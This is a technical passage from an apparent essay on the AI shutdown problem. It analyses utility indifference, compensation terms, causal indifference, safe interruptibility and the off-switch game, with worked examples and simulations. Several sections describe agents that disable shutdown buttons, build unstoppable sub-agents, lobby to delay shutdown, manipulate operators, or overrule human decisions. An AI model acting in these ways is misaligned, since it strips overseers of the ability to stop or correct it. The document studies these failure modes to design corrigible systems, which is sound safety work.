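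To make an agent indifferent to shutdown with a fixed payoff, a designer has to know in advance how much utility the agent will be able to get from operating normally. Even a correct figure soon goes out of date as the agent's circumstances change. Soares and colleagues give the example of an agent that starts out indifferent and then wins the lottery, which gives it much more to lose from shutdown and therefore a reason to prevent it. A large loss would instead give the agent a reason to want to be shut down.

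### Compensation for being shut down

Soares and colleagues therefore let the payoff adjust itself. If nobody presses the button, the agent's utility is $U_N$. If somebody does, it is $U_S + f(a_1)$, where

$$f(a_1) = E[U_N \mid \text{no press}; a_1] - E[U_S \mid \text{press}; a_1].$$

$E$ is the expected value, calculated assuming the conditions after the bar. The first part of $f$ is a bonus equal to the normal utility the agent would have expected if nobody had pressed the button, which removes its reason to prevent a press. The second part subtracts the shutdown utility the agent expects after a press, so it has no reason to cause one either.

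The term $f$ depends only on the agent's first action, so it adds the same amount to every option for the second action and cannot change their order. The definition is therefore not circular, even though its expectations depend on the second action, which depends on $U$, which contains $f$. After a press, the agent shuts down because $U_S$ ranks that action highest, which meets the first condition.

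Before the press, the two parts make the cases equal:

$$E[U \mid \text{press}; a_1] = E[U_S \mid \text{press}; a_1] + f(a_1) = E[U_N \mid \text{no press}; a_1].$$

An action is now worth the same with or without a press, so the chance of a press doesn't affect its overall value. On the building site, ordinary work has $f = 10 - c$, so with a press it is worth $c + 10 - c = 10$ for any $c$. Hiding or faking a fault is worth 9 by the same calculation. The agent therefore works honestly, and it will not give up any normal utility merely to make a press more or less likely.

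The agent therefore chooses its first action exactly as if it were maximising $U_N$ and were certain that nobody would press the button. If nobody presses it, the agent continues to maximise $U_N$. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, call this behaviour "effective disbelief". The agent may know that a press is coming, but the knowledge does not affect its choices. In one of Holtman's simulations, which used a variant of the compensation term, the agent interrupted production to improve its petrol line just before the press and never got to use the improvement.

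### Two machines worth the same

An agent that ignores the button press in this way also ignores what happens after it. Suppose the agent on the building site is writing the control software for a crane and has two designs, each worth 10 in normal operation. With the first, the crane stops safely when someone presses the shutdown button, and the shutdown utility is 0. With the second, the crane keeps swinging its load after the press, and the shutdown utility is −1,000,000.

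For the obedient machine, the compensation is $f = 10 - 0 = 10$, so the total after a press is $0 + 10 = 10$. For the disobedient machine, it is

$$f = 10 - (-1{,}000{,}000) = 1{,}000{,}010,$$

and the total after a press is $-1{,}000{,}000 + 1{,}000{,}010 = 10$. Without a press, each machine is worth 10 anyway. The two designs therefore tie at 10, however likely a press is. The penalty part of $f$ subtracts the expected shutdown utility, and subtracting a large negative number adds a large positive one, so the agent gets back the whole cost of the harm.

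Now suppose that leaving out the stopping code makes the disobedient machine slightly faster, so that it is worth 10.001 in normal operation. Its compensation rises to 1,000,010.001 and its total after a press to 10.001, so the agent builds it. Replacing the million with a billion would change nothing, because the compensation would grow by the same amount. Soares and colleagues prove in general that if one action is better than another by any positive amount of normal utility, the agent takes it, no matter how much worse it is under the shutdown utility.

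Without compensation, the agent would have cared a great deal about the difference. Even if the chance of a press were only one in 100,000, the disobedient machine's expected loss from a press would be 10 points, about the machine's entire value. Compensation stops the agent from sacrificing work to interfere with the button, but it also makes the agent indifferent to whether the button will still stop anything.

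The theorems settle the agent's choice only when one option is strictly better. They cover the machine worth 10.001 against the one worth 10, but not the original pair, worth 10 each. Both designs in that pair are optimal, and the model does not determine which one the agent builds. Soares and colleagues define the agent's choice as "the" action that maximises expected utility, as if there were always only one. The original pair has a safety margin of zero, and adding 0.001 to the disobedient machine's value lowers the margin to −0.001. If the obedient machine were worth 0.001 more instead, the agent would build it, but only because it worked slightly better before any button press.

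On a real building site, the agent's failure to prepare for shutdown is therefore a likelier problem than an exact tie. Code that stops a crane safely takes time to write and test, and this agent won't spend any time on it for the sake of shutdown. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) reports a similar failure in another formal model, where a simple version of indifference did not lead systems to preserve shutdown behavior in the agents they built. *Human Control* gives conditions under which indifference ensures that an agent follows a shutdown instruction, but notes that indifferent agents do not prepare for one.

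Holtman's simulations show both the tie and the strict preference. The factory agent could build a second petrol line run by a sub-agent that either obeyed a stop signal or ignored it, for the same investment. Without compensation, the agent chose the stoppable version because it counted the losses that an unstoppable line would cause after the stop button was pressed. With compensation, it was indifferent between them. In another run, a process was going to destroy the agent's ability to make electric cars, the only useful thing it could do after the press. The agent could prevent this by giving up one car. Only the agent without compensation did so, and the other agent's production fell to zero a few steps after the press. These agents plan perfectly in a toy world, so the runs illustrate the mathematics and are not evidence about how trained systems behave.

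Holtman also tested an exact tie involving the button. At one step, the agent could press the button or disable it, and either action multiplied that step's car production by a chosen factor. With a factor of 0.99, the agent left the button alone. With a factor of 1.01, it either pressed or disabled the button, since both brought the same gain. With a factor of exactly 1, all three options were optimal. Holtman's basic definition of the agent does not specify which optimal action it takes, so the simulator printed all three. For the formal proofs, Holtman added a rule that the agent takes an optimal action that leaves its reward function unchanged when possible. It could settle any remaining ties by, for example, taking the shortest command that comes first in alphabetical order. This rule protects the reward function but does not necessarily prevent the agent from pressing or disabling the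 button.

Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, later broke a similar tie by giving the agent a small bonus for accepting changes to its goal, but acknowledged that even this bonus does not strictly discourage the agent from blocking the changes when it can do so without losing anything.

Reducing the compensation would restore some concern for shutdown. Holtman tried giving the agent only 90 per cent of it. After a press, the obedient machine is then worth $0 + 0.9 \times 10 = 9$, and the disobedient one is worth $-1{,}000{,}000 + 0.9 \times 1{,}000{,}010 = -99{,}991$. Even with its advantage of 0.001, the disobedient machine is worth less on average unless the chance of a press is below about one in a hundred million. But the obedient machine is now worth 10 without a press and 9 with one, so the agent has a reason to prevent a press. Accordingly, Holtman's agent no longer built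 the unstoppable line, but it lobbied a little to delay the press.

Soares and colleagues trace the problem to a conflict between the fourth and fifth conditions. An agent that acts exactly like a maximiser of $U_N$ before the button is pressed cannot also give up normal utility to keep its machines stoppable. Telling it to put shutdown above everything else would be no better, because it might use up enormous resources repeatedly checking that it could still shut down. The designer has to decide how much normal utility the agent should give up to keep shutdown working, and full compensation sets that amount at zero.

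### Pressing the button after bad news

The compensation term can also give an agent a strict incentive to arrange its own shutdown. Suppose the normal utility is 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. The agent can watch the toss, or it can first build a mechanical arm that presses the shutdown button if the coin lands tails. Whether anyone else presses the button doesn't depend on the coin.

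If the agent only watches, it expects the coin to land heads half the time, so the case where the button isn't pressed is worth $0.5 \times 10 + 0.5 \times 0 = 5$. Compensation makes the pressed case worth 5 too. If the agent builds the arm, the button stays unpressed only when the coin lands heads, so the unpressed case is worth 10, and compensation raises the pressed case to 10 as well. Building the arm therefore doubles the agent's expected utility, although the coin still lands tails half the time.

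This is consistent with the result that the agent won't sacrifice normal utility to change the chance of a press. That result concerns normal utility *given that nobody presses*, and the arm raises this figure by moving the bad outcomes into the pressed case. The agent therefore gains from linking the press to bad luck, whether or not a press becomes more likely overall. It would give up almost 5 points for the arm, so the second and third conditions fail once the agent can make the press depend on other events. A favourable tie-breaking rule would not help, because the agent strictly prefers having the arm.

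By the same reasoning, the agent would have a reason to remove an arm that already pressed the button on heads. With the arm in place, the unpressed case would contain only tails and be worth 0, and removing the arm would bring its value back to 5. Soares and colleagues point out that programmers can have the same effect as the arm. If they would switch the agent off after an event that it rates very highly, the agent has an incentive to change their minds in advance. An agent that cannot reach the button could commit itself to doing something destructive whenever its luck is bad, so that the programmers press the button. Soares and colleagues compare this to a standard complaint about *evidential decision theory*, which judges an action by what it indicates about the world instead of by what it causes. The complaint is that the theory recommends managing the news. They suggest that some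 form of counterfactual reasoning might remove the problem.

Holtman added the arm to the factory simulation. In one step, the agent could gamble on making twenty cars or none instead of the usual ten, and the arm pressed the button if the agent lost. An agent with no compensation took the gamble only when its chance of winning was 70 per cent, the highest Holtman tried. An agent with the compensation term of Soares and colleagues took it every time, even at 30 per cent.

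### Armstrong's original proposal

Stuart Armstrong, who co-wrote the 2015 paper, had proposed compensation in a 2010 report, *Utility indifference*. In the report's example, somebody sits with a finger on a detonator, ready to blow up an AI at the first sign of rebellion. An AI that loses utility by being blown up has a reason to seize the explosives before it rebels. If it valued being blown up as highly as succeeding, Armstrong argued, it would probably rebel without touching the explosives, since a simpler plan has fewer ways to fail. This argument depends on interference using up resources or adding risk to the plan. If the AI could cut the detonator's wire without doing either, cutting it and leaving it would tie.

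To produce the indifference, Armstrong placed a random event, such as a quantum measurement, in the path of the detonation signal. The signal nearly always gets through, but there is a small chance that the event blocks it. If $u$ is the AI's original utility, its new utility in any world where the signal gets through is

$$v = u - U(E_1) + U(E_0).$$

Here $E_1$ and $E_0$ are sets of worlds with the same history up to the random event, which lets the signal through in $E_1$ and blocks it in $E_0$, and $U(E)$ is the expected original utility within a set. The AI therefore values a successful detonation exactly as much as a failed one, and it acts as if the explosives will never go off. An attraction of the method was that people could apply it without understanding $u$.

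The AI must always assign some probability to the signal being blocked. If it becomes certain that the signal will get through, calculating $U(E_0)$ means dividing zero by zero. The later term has the same problem, because it needs an expected value for the case in which nobody presses the button. Holtman's agent predicts presses perfectly, so this undefined value kept coming up in the simulator. When Holtman set it to zero, the agent went back to lobbying for delay.

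Armstrong's formula compares only worlds with the same history, which prevents an agent from gaining by arranging to be destroyed if it loses a bet. In the online discussion of *AI indifference through utility manipulation*, a forum version of the proposal, a commenter described a lottery ticket with a 1 per cent chance of gaining 99 and a 99 per cent chance of losing 1, which is worth 0 on average. The commenter argued that an agent indifferent to its destruction could buy the ticket and arrange to be destroyed if it lost, and that it would value this plan at 99 because it would have won in every world where it survived. Armstrong replied that the formula compares being destroyed after losing only with surviving after losing, so the plan gains nothing, and the commenter accepted this.

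With matched histories, the two actions in the coin problem tie again. If the coin lands tails and the arm presses the button, the agent gets what it would have had after tails with no press, which is 0. Building the arm is then worth $0.5 \times 10 + 0.5 \times 0 = 5$, the same as watching. If the arm is free, the agent has no reason to prefer either action. Holtman's variant, which calculates compensation from the moment of the press, behaves this way. In the factory, that agent considered only the odds, not the arm. It was indifferent to the gamble at even odds and took it at better ones, so the button was still pressed whenever it lost.

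Matching histories still leaves the agent indifferent to what happens after the shutdown button is pressed. Arbital credits this criticism to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Benja Fallenstein, and restates Armstrong's proposal with separate normal and shutdown utilities, so that the correction subtracts the shutdown utility. If the agent takes into account how the correction will change in future, an action that makes shutdown more harmful lowers the shutdown utility but raises the correction by the same amount. The agent therefore acts as though only the normal utility mattered, as it did with the two machines. If it instead judges the future by its present correction, it will disapprove of later versions of itself that use a different one. Arbital's lesson is "never put a negative sign in front of a utility function".

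Arbital's argument supports the conclusion that an agent able to rewrite its own code has no reason to keep its shutdown function. Arbital goes slightly further and concludes that the agent will not keep it. But if keeping the function has no downside for the agent, keeping and removing it are tied, and the agent removes it only if its tie-breaking rule selects removal. *Learning values versus indifference* describes a similar position for agents whose values change as they learn. Indifference gives these agents no incentive to manipulate the learning process or to preserve it.

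Soares and colleagues wrote that Armstrong's version avoided the failure to preserve shutdown. Armstrong was less confident. *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (2015) lists the failure among the problems that a small change to the method might solve. Armstrong also accepts that an indifferent AI may take its shutdown button apart if it needs the raw materials, so designers would have to combine indifference with more active protection. He accepts, too, that such an agent will sacrifice anything it might value later for a tiny gain now, and calls this "a feature of the setup, not a bug", because indifference requires it.

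## When indifference is enough for safety

An indifferent agent gains nothing by changing the chance of a shutdown request, but it may still change that chance when it loses nothing by doing so, or as a side effect of doing something else. Whether indifference keeps people safe therefore depends on what the agent's best policies do. *Human Control* states conditions under which those policies do no harm.

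### Obedience, vigilance and caution

The model in *Human Control* has the same three steps as the one by Soares and colleagues, but also includes the interests of the person in charge. Between the agent's two actions, the person either requests shutdown ($H=0$) or does not ($H=1$). After the agent's second action, either everything shuts down ($S=0$), including any other agents it built, or something keeps running. The person has their own utility, $W$, which may differ from the one the agent maximises. A value of zero is neutral.

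A policy is *obedient* if a request always leads to shutdown:

$$P(S=0 \mid \mathrm{do}(H=0)) = 1.$$

The expression $\mathrm{do}(H=0)$ means that somebody sets the request by hand. The policy must therefore obey even requests that would never come up in normal operation.

Obeying shutdown requests does little good if the agent has tricked the person into never making one. A policy ensures *vigilance* if the person always requests shutdown when, given what they can see, shutdown would serve them better than letting the agent continue. They may also request it when they don't need to.

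An agent could meet both conditions by making itself indispensable. If a hospital's power comes to depend on the agent, the staff may never have a good moment to switch it off, however much they regret installing it. *Caution* rules this out by requiring $E[W_{S=0}] \ge 0$, meaning that if somebody forced the agent to shut down, the person would on average be no worse off than neutral.

A policy that is obedient, vigilant and cautious is called *shutdown instructable*, and its expected utility for the person is at least zero. Whenever shutdown would be better for the person, they ask for it and the agent shuts down. Otherwise, letting the agent continue is at least as good as shutting it down. The policy therefore does at least as well as always shutting down, and caution guarantees that always shutting down has an expected utility of at least zero.

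*Weak* shutdown instructability relaxes the obedience condition to $P(H=0, S\neq 0)=0$, meaning that the agent never ignores a request that actually occurs. If the wire to the shutdown button is cut but nobody ever has a reason to press it, the policy can be weakly instructable but not fully so. The person still benefits, because the argument above uses only requests that occur. But the cut wire matters if the person's wishes change. *Human Control* proves that a policy is obedient and ensures vigilance if and only if the person would do at least as well as under shutdown after any change in their wishes and requests that leaves them vigilant.

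These definitions describe what a policy does, regardless of which utility function produced it. Two policies can therefore tie in value while only one is shutdown instructable.

### What the guarantee assumes

Proposition 16 of *Human Control* concerns agents that receive the compensation term of Soares and colleagues. The shutdown utility is $-k$ if anything keeps running and 0 otherwise. If $\pi_1$ is the policy's first step and $\pi_2$ its second, the agent chooses a first step that maximises normal utility on the assumption that no request comes:

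$$\pi_1 \in \arg\max_{\pi_1'} E^{\pi_1',\,\pi_2}[\,U_N \mid H=1\,].$$

The proposition guarantees a weakly shutdown instructable policy, for some value of $k$, if four conditions hold:

1. Every policy $(\pi_1,\pi_2)$ whose first step satisfies this formula ensures vigilance.
2. For every such policy, there is a second step $\pi_2'$ that would make $(\pi_1,\pi_2')$ obey every request that occurs.
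3. Under every policy, there is some chance of a request and some chance of none.
4. Every policy is cautious.

The word "every" in the first two conditions covers ties. If ten first steps are equally good, all ten must leave the person vigilant and all ten must leave shutdown possible. The conclusion holds however the agent breaks the tie, which makes it an every-optimal guarantee. But the designer must show separately that the tied first steps are safe, because the proposition assumes it. *Human Control* calls this a "bridging assumption" between indifference and vigilance.

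The two tied crane designs show how easily the assumption fails. Building either one is an optimal first step, but if the agent builds the crane that ignores the button, no second step can shut everything down, which violates the second condition.

In the second step, the penalty $k$ gives the agent a strict reason to obey if it still can. The proof sets $k$ above $2\zeta/p$, where $\zeta$ is the largest possible magnitude of the expected normal utility and $p$ is the smallest probability with which any disobedient policy ignores a request. If $\zeta$ is 10 and every disobedient policy ignores a request at least 1 per cent of the time, any penalty above 2,000 is enough. A smallest probability exists because the model has finitely many policies, all of them deterministic.

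### Making the agent prepare for a request

*Causal indifference*, which *Human Control* credits to a 2016 proposal by the researcher Jessica Taylor, drops the compensation. The agent instead maximises

$$E[\,U_N \mid \mathrm{do}(H=1)\,] + E[\,U_S \mid \mathrm{do}(H=0)\,].$$

The agent imagines that somebody has set the instruction by hand, once to "carry on" and once to "shut down", and adds up how well its policy does in the two cases. Its actions can't change the weight of either case, so it gains nothing by influencing the request. But what happens after a request now counts in full. The obedient crane scores $10 + 0 = 10$ and the disobedient one scores $10 - k$, where $k$ is the penalty for disobeying. Even if the disobedient crane scored 10.001 in normal operation, the agent would build the obedient one for any penalty above 0.001.

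Setting the instruction by hand also removes the reward for building a mechanical arm that presses the button after tails. If somebody imposes "no press" however the coin lands, the expected normal utility is 5 with or without the arm. Building the arm therefore ties with not building it if construction uses up no utility, and is worse if it uses up any.

Armstrong's forum post *All the indifference designs* describes a different fault in his 2010 design, which randomly blocks the button's signal. People who press a button and see nothing happen may behave very differently from people who chose not to press it, so the agent compares shutdown with the wrong alternative. Causal indifference instead compares shutdown with what would happen if no one had requested it.

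Proposition 17 of *Human Control* gives conditions under which causal indifference produces a fully shutdown instructable policy. At least one obedient policy must exist, and for every sufficiently large $k$ the optimal policies must ensure vigilance and be cautious. The obedience requirement is much weaker than before. One obedient policy is enough because the penalty makes every disobedient policy worse than it, so the safety margin for obedience is positive by construction. The penalty does not ensure vigilance in this way, so the designer must still assume that no optimal policy undermines it.

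### Manipulation as a side effect

Example 25 in *Human Control* describes a case where that assumption fails for both methods. An AI system can manipulate its operator before the operator decides whether to request shutdown. Half the time the operator would be better off if the system kept running, and half the time if it shut down. The operator always decides correctly unless manipulated, in which case an operator who should request shutdown fails to do so half the time. The system obeys the operator's decision. If the operator doesn't request shutdown, the system earns 1 point for running, plus a bonus of $b$ if it has manipulated the operator.

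Suppose that running is worth 1 to an operator who wants it and −3 to one who does not, and that shutdown is worth 0. Honesty gives the operator $0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 0 = 0.5$ on average. Manipulation gives

$$0.5 \times 1 + 0.25 \times (-3) + 0.25 \times 0 = -0.25,$$

which is worse than never running the system. But under either form of indifference, manipulation scores $1 + b$ and honesty scores 1, so the system manipulates the operator whenever $b$ is positive.

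*Human Control* states a result of −0.25, but the formulas printed with the example do not produce it. Swapping "and" with "or" in the rule for the operator's request, and 3 with 4 in the operator's utility, gives −0.25 and also makes the formulas match the example's description in words.

If the bonus falls to zero, honesty and manipulation both score 1. One optimal policy is worth 0.5 to the operator and another −0.25, and neither method gives the system a reason to choose the one that is better for the operator. The safety margin is $-b$, so honesty becomes the only optimal policy as soon as manipulation carries any penalty for the system. Proposition 16 applies to neither the tied case nor the case with a bonus, because its first condition requires every optimal first step to leave the operator vigilant.

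The system in this example manipulates the operator to get the bonus. It has no incentive to prevent shutdown requests, but the manipulation prevents them as a side effect. *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models* (Carey, 2024) names the two kinds of influence. An agent has an *instrumental control incentive* over something if it can raise its expected utility by influencing that thing. An *impact incentive* also covers influence that is only a by-product. Indifference removes the control incentive over the shutdown request. This rules out an agent that spends time or money purely to make a request less likely, but not one that flatters its users to increase sales and, as a side effect, keeps them from switching it off.

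Carey's definition of a *response incentive* is closer to what a designer would want for the shutdown command itself. An agent has a response incentive for a variable if that variable influences the agent's decision under *all* optimal policies. If the agent has no response incentive for the shutdown command, at least one optimal policy ignores the command, and the designer has to worry about which policy the agent follows.

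### A slight cost or a slight benefit

Carey's earlier paper, *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, showed how small a difference can determine whether an indifferent agent stays where its shutdown button works. In Carey's examples, the system tries to learn what a person values, but there is a 10 per cent chance that a programming error has reversed a sign in its reward function. Its programmers have hard-coded it to shut down on request, but the button works in only one state. Under a naive form of indifference, the system's reward for shutting down in that state equals the reward it would expect from continuing.

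The system can also take a detour around the button. If the detour is slightly worse for the system than the direct route, a faulty system goes through the button state and the person can stop it. The person can then win by asking first for a modest, safe action and then for shutdown. A correct system performs the safe action. A faulty one ignores the first instruction, reaches the button and shuts down. In a version of the game with no detour, this strategy gives the person a payoff of 1 with a correct system and 0 with a faulty one, or 0.9 on average.

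If the detour instead brings a slight benefit, the faulty system takes it, and no instruction can stop it. In half of these cases, or 5 per cent of all games, the person loses 50. That lowers the expected result by 2.5, and no strategy for giving instructions can bring it above zero. Carey sees no reason to expect that avoiding the button will bring a loss rather than a benefit.

Adjusting the reward so that the two routes are always worth the same would remove this sensitivity, but it would not determine which route the system takes. Carey considers having the system defer to the human whenever it is indifferent, but rejects this rule because the system would be indifferent wherever it could shut down or affect the chance of shutdown. It would therefore defer almost constantly and lose the autonomy that made it useful.

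Carey's objection is right if deferring means handing over the whole decision. But the system could let the human choose only among the tied options, which in the shutdown-button case are shutting down and the system's best alternative. The system would then stop when told to and otherwise do what it judged best. This narrower rule seems to sacrifice much less, although it helps only while the tie is exact and the system has read the human's instruction correctly.

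### Interrupting an agent while it learns

An agent that learns from experience may come to avoid interruptions without planning to, because they lower the rewards it collects. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that earns more for carrying boxes in from outside than for sorting them indoors. Half the time it rains, and a person has to shut the robot down and carry it inside. The lost rewards lead the robot to underestimate the value of outdoor work, so it may learn to stay indoors.

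Their remedy is to treat an interruption as a temporary change in the agent's behaviour instead of an event in its surroundings. When an operator gives the signal, the agent follows an *interruption policy*, such as standing still, with probability $\theta$. The agent is *safely interruptible* if, in the long run, its own policy does as well as one that would be optimal if nobody interrupted it again. The probability $\theta$ has to rise towards 1 gradually, because constant interruptions could keep the agent from exploring enough to learn its task.

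Whether this works depends on how the agent learns. Q-learning and Sarsa, two standard methods, both keep an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the total future reward from taking action $a$ in state $s$. After each step, they move the estimate towards a target, which consists of the reward $r$ just received plus the discounted value of the next state $s'$:

$$\text{Q-learning: } r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') \qquad\qquad \text{Sarsa: } r + \gamma\, Q(s',a_{\text{next}}).$$

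Q-learning updates its value estimates using the best action available in the next state, whatever the agent does there. Sarsa uses the action the agent takes, even if an interruption forces it.

Orseau and Armstrong show the consequence with a small example. An agent can stay in room A and earn 0.9 per step, or go to room B and earn 1 per step from then on. With a discount factor of 0.5, staying is worth 1.8 and going is worth 2. But at least half the time in room B, interruptions force the agent into an action that earns nothing. With those interruptions, going is worth at most $1 + 0.5 \times 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.75$. Sarsa therefore learns to stay in room A, where nobody interrupts it. Q-learning still values going at 2 and keeps entering room B. Sarsa becomes safely interruptible if its updates use an action drawn from the agent's own policy instead of the forced one.

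The proofs for these methods assume a finite environment in which the agent can get from any state to any other, and they describe only what happens in the limit. Orseau and Armstrong prove a weaker version, about average performance, for an idealised agent that can learn any deterministic environment a computer could simulate. They present this result as a counterexample to the fear that a superintelligent agent must resist shutdown, and leave open whether it extends to methods that search for a policy directly.

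The paper's definitions of an optimal policy and of the agent's choice both allow ties to be broken arbitrarily. Safe interruptibility is a condition on value, so it doesn't determine which of two equally valued actions the agent takes. Suppose a switch blocks the operator's signal, and flipping it earns the same reward as working. The estimated values of flipping the switch and leaving it alone converge to the same number, so an agent that always flips it can satisfy the definition as well as one that never does. The theorem shows that the agent won't learn to avoid interruptions on the grounds that they reduce its reward, but it doesn't guarantee that operators will still be able to interrupt the agent.

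Because the agent acts as though it will not be interrupted again, it does not prepare for interruptions. Orseau and Armstrong give the example of an agent that people switch off at 2 a.m. every day. The agent should finish or secure its work beforehand, but they suggest that getting it to do so may require a completely different solution.

### Indifference and sensible bets

Ignoring the chance of shutdown also distorts an agent's other decisions. The forum post *An Impossibility Proof Relevant to the Shutdown Problem and Corrigibility* proves that some distortion is unavoidable. It considers an agent with a utility function $U$ and an event, such as a button press, that the agent should not try to influence. The proof uses two conditions:

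- *Sane pure bets*: if two actions make the event equally likely, the agent prefers the one with the higher expected utility.
- *Weak indifference*: if one action has a higher expected utility than another given that the event happens, and also given that it does not, the agent prefers that action.

An agent that broke weak indifference would sometimes give up utility in both cases just to change how likely each one is. No agent can satisfy both conditions in every situation without having cyclic preferences, though each condition looks reasonable.

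In the post's example, Northland and Southland are at war, and the agent can send a courier to either country with a bet on either side. The courier is a persuasive pacifist who will probably talk the local king into surrendering. Carrying a bet against the host country costs an extra 0.1.

| Courier goes to | Bet on | If Northland wins | If Southland wins | Chance Northland wins | Expected utility |
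|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Northland | Northland | 1.0 | 0.0 | 10% | 0.1 |
| Northland | Southland | −0.1 | 0.9 | 10% | 0.8 |
| Southland | Southland | 0.0 | 1.0 | 90% | 0.1 |
| Southland | Northland | 0.9 | −0.1 | 90% | 0.8 |

Suppose the agent plans to send the courier to Northland with a bet on Northland. Southland will then probably win, so the sane pure bets condition requires the agent to prefer betting on Southland. A bet on Southland pays 0.1 more, whoever wins, if the courier takes it to Southland, so weak indifference requires the agent to prefer sending it there. But with the courier going to Southland, Northland will probably win, so the agent must prefer betting on Northland. That bet pays 0.1 more, whoever wins, if the courier takes it to Northland, so the agent must prefer its original plan. The same cycle can arise for any utility function that distinguishes at least two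 outcomes.

A more familiar idea of indifference leads to the same conflict. It requires the agent to treat two actions as tied if they have the same expected utility as each other given a press, and also given no press. The post shows that an agent with transitive preferences that meets this requirement and makes sane pure bets must also satisfy weak indifference. Designers who insist on such exact ties therefore have to accept some bad bets.

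The agent of Soares and colleagues can accept very bad bets. It would accept one that creates one paperclip if nobody presses the button and destroys a million if somebody does, however likely a press is. A causally indifferent agent would take the same bet if its shutdown utility penalised only a failure to shut down, because paperclips lost after a press would not affect its score. If a designer included those losses in the shutdown utility, the agent would refuse the bet. But because its score gives the two cases fixed weights, it would still accept a bet that raises utility by 2 if nobody presses the button and lowers it by 1 if somebody does, even if a press were 90 per cent likely.

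One commenter replied that a safe agent should not always make sane pure bets. Suppose an AI must raise human intelligence. It can run careful studies with people's cooperation, or release a virus that raises intelligence sooner and also makes people love the AI and never want to switch it off. If the chance that someone presses the shutdown button is close to zero either way, an AI that makes sane pure bets prefers the virus. The commenter proposed a weighted version of causal indifference instead, but this seems to have the same fault as Example 25. When the instruction is set by hand, the virus still brings the benefits sooner, and the score doesn't count the change in people's wishes, which is a side effect.

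Another commenter questioned the goal of indifference and argued that an agent should want to shut down when its users want it to. A third commenter replied that an agent that wanted this, but also wanted to keep running, would have a reason to influence what its users want. It could influence them by being helpful or by making them believe it was helpful.

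## Giving the agent a strict reason to accept shutdown

An indifferent agent has no reason to interfere with its off switch or to protect it. To make the safety margin positive, a designer has to give the agent something to gain from accepting shutdown. One possible gain is information, since a person who reaches for the switch may know that the agent is about to make a mistake.

### The off-switch game

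*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models this idea as a game between a robot and a person. The robot's objective is the person's utility, but it doesn't know how much its current plan is worth to that person. It can carry out the plan at once, for example by disabling the off switch first. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can propose the plan and wait while the person either lets it go ahead or switches the robot off.

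Suppose the plan is worth 10 or −6 with equal probability, and the person knows which. Acting at once is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−6) = 2. If the robot waits, a rational person permits the plan when it is worth 10 and presses the switch when it is worth −6, so waiting is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5. Waiting is worth 3 more because it avoids a loss of 6 half the time.

In general, if $U$ is the value of the plan, waiting beats the best alternative by

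$$\Delta = \min\{\,E[U \mid U>0]\,P(U>0),\; E[-U \mid U<0]\,P(U<0)\,\}.$$

The first term is the advantage over switching off (here 5), and the second is the advantage over acting at once (here 3). Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that $\Delta$ is never negative, and that it is positive whenever the robot thinks the plan could be either good or bad. Waiting is then the only optimal choice, so this is an every-optimal guarantee.

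The robot's reason to accept shutdown depends on the person deciding whether to press the switch based on the plan's worth. If lightning tripped the switch half the time regardless of that worth, waiting would have an expected value of only 1, compared with 2 for acting at once, so the robot would do better to act.

Whether the robot has a strict reason to defer also depends on its uncertainty about the plan. A robot that is certain the plan is worth 10 expects a rational person to permit it, so acting at once and asking first tie at 10. If asking carries a penalty of even 0.01, acting at once becomes the only optimal choice. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* proves that when asking is penalised, a robot with no uncertainty never defers, even to a perfectly rational person. It advises people who want to stay in charge not to penalise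 the robot for asking.

The advantage of waiting becomes small well before the robot is certain. If the plan has a probability $q$ of being worth −6, and acting still looks better than switching off, waiting beats acting by $6q$. That is 3 when $q$ is 50 per cent but only 0.06 when $q$ is 1 per cent. The robot's incentive to ask therefore shrinks as it learns what its user wants.

### When the person or the robot is wrong

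A robot that maximises people's utility will allow for their mistakes. Suppose the person makes the wrong choice with probability $r$, regardless of the plan's value. In the even-odds example, waiting is then worth $5 - 8r$, so the robot waits as long as the person errs less than 37.5 per cent of the time. But if the robot assigns only a 1 per cent chance to the plan being harmful, it waits only if the person errs less than about 0.6 per cent of the time, so it would overrule someone who is right 99 times in 100.

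Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept this, and think that overruling people is sometimes correct. Their example is a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, which should not offer the toddler a big red off switch. They also study a person whose mistakes become rarer as the stakes rise. If the robot's belief about the plan's value is a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, then

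$$\Delta = \sigma^2 s - |\mu|\,c,$$

where $c$ is the probability that the person overrules the robot's best guess, and $s$ is the average rate at which the chance of permission rises with the plan's value. A person who presses at random has $s = 0$, so the robot never gains by waiting.

A designer could try to keep the robot more uncertain than its evidence warrants. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, this strengthened the robot's incentive to wait but made it less useful, especially when it had more actions to choose from. The robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence.

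A more serious problem arises when the robot's *prior*, meaning what it believes before it sees any evidence, is wrong. If the robot is certain that the plan is worth 10 when it is really worth −6, it calculates that acting is harmless, and the person loses 6. Pressing the switch can't change this belief, because the robot gave the true value a probability of zero. *Human Control* notes that an inaccurate prior undermines instructions meant to correct important errors in such a system. The guarantee therefore depends on the robot's beliefs being roughly right, but people want an off switch partly in case those beliefs are wrong.

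*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* addresses some of these objections by having the robot learn the person's utility from noisy choices. In 1,000 simulated games, each with 30 comparisons to learn from, a robot that kept only a single best estimate never deferred. Robots that tracked their uncertainty sometimes deferred, even when using rough approximations. This is a good reason to represent uncertainty, but it doesn't answer the objection about priors, because the simulation drew the person's utilities from the same family of functions that the robots assumed. According to the paper, the guarantee can also fail when the person and the robot hold different beliefs about the world.

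Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also point out that in their game, the robot can learn about the plan only from the person's decision. But a robot with other sources of information might disable the switch, learn what it needs elsewhere and then decide alone.

### Choices that people cannot rank

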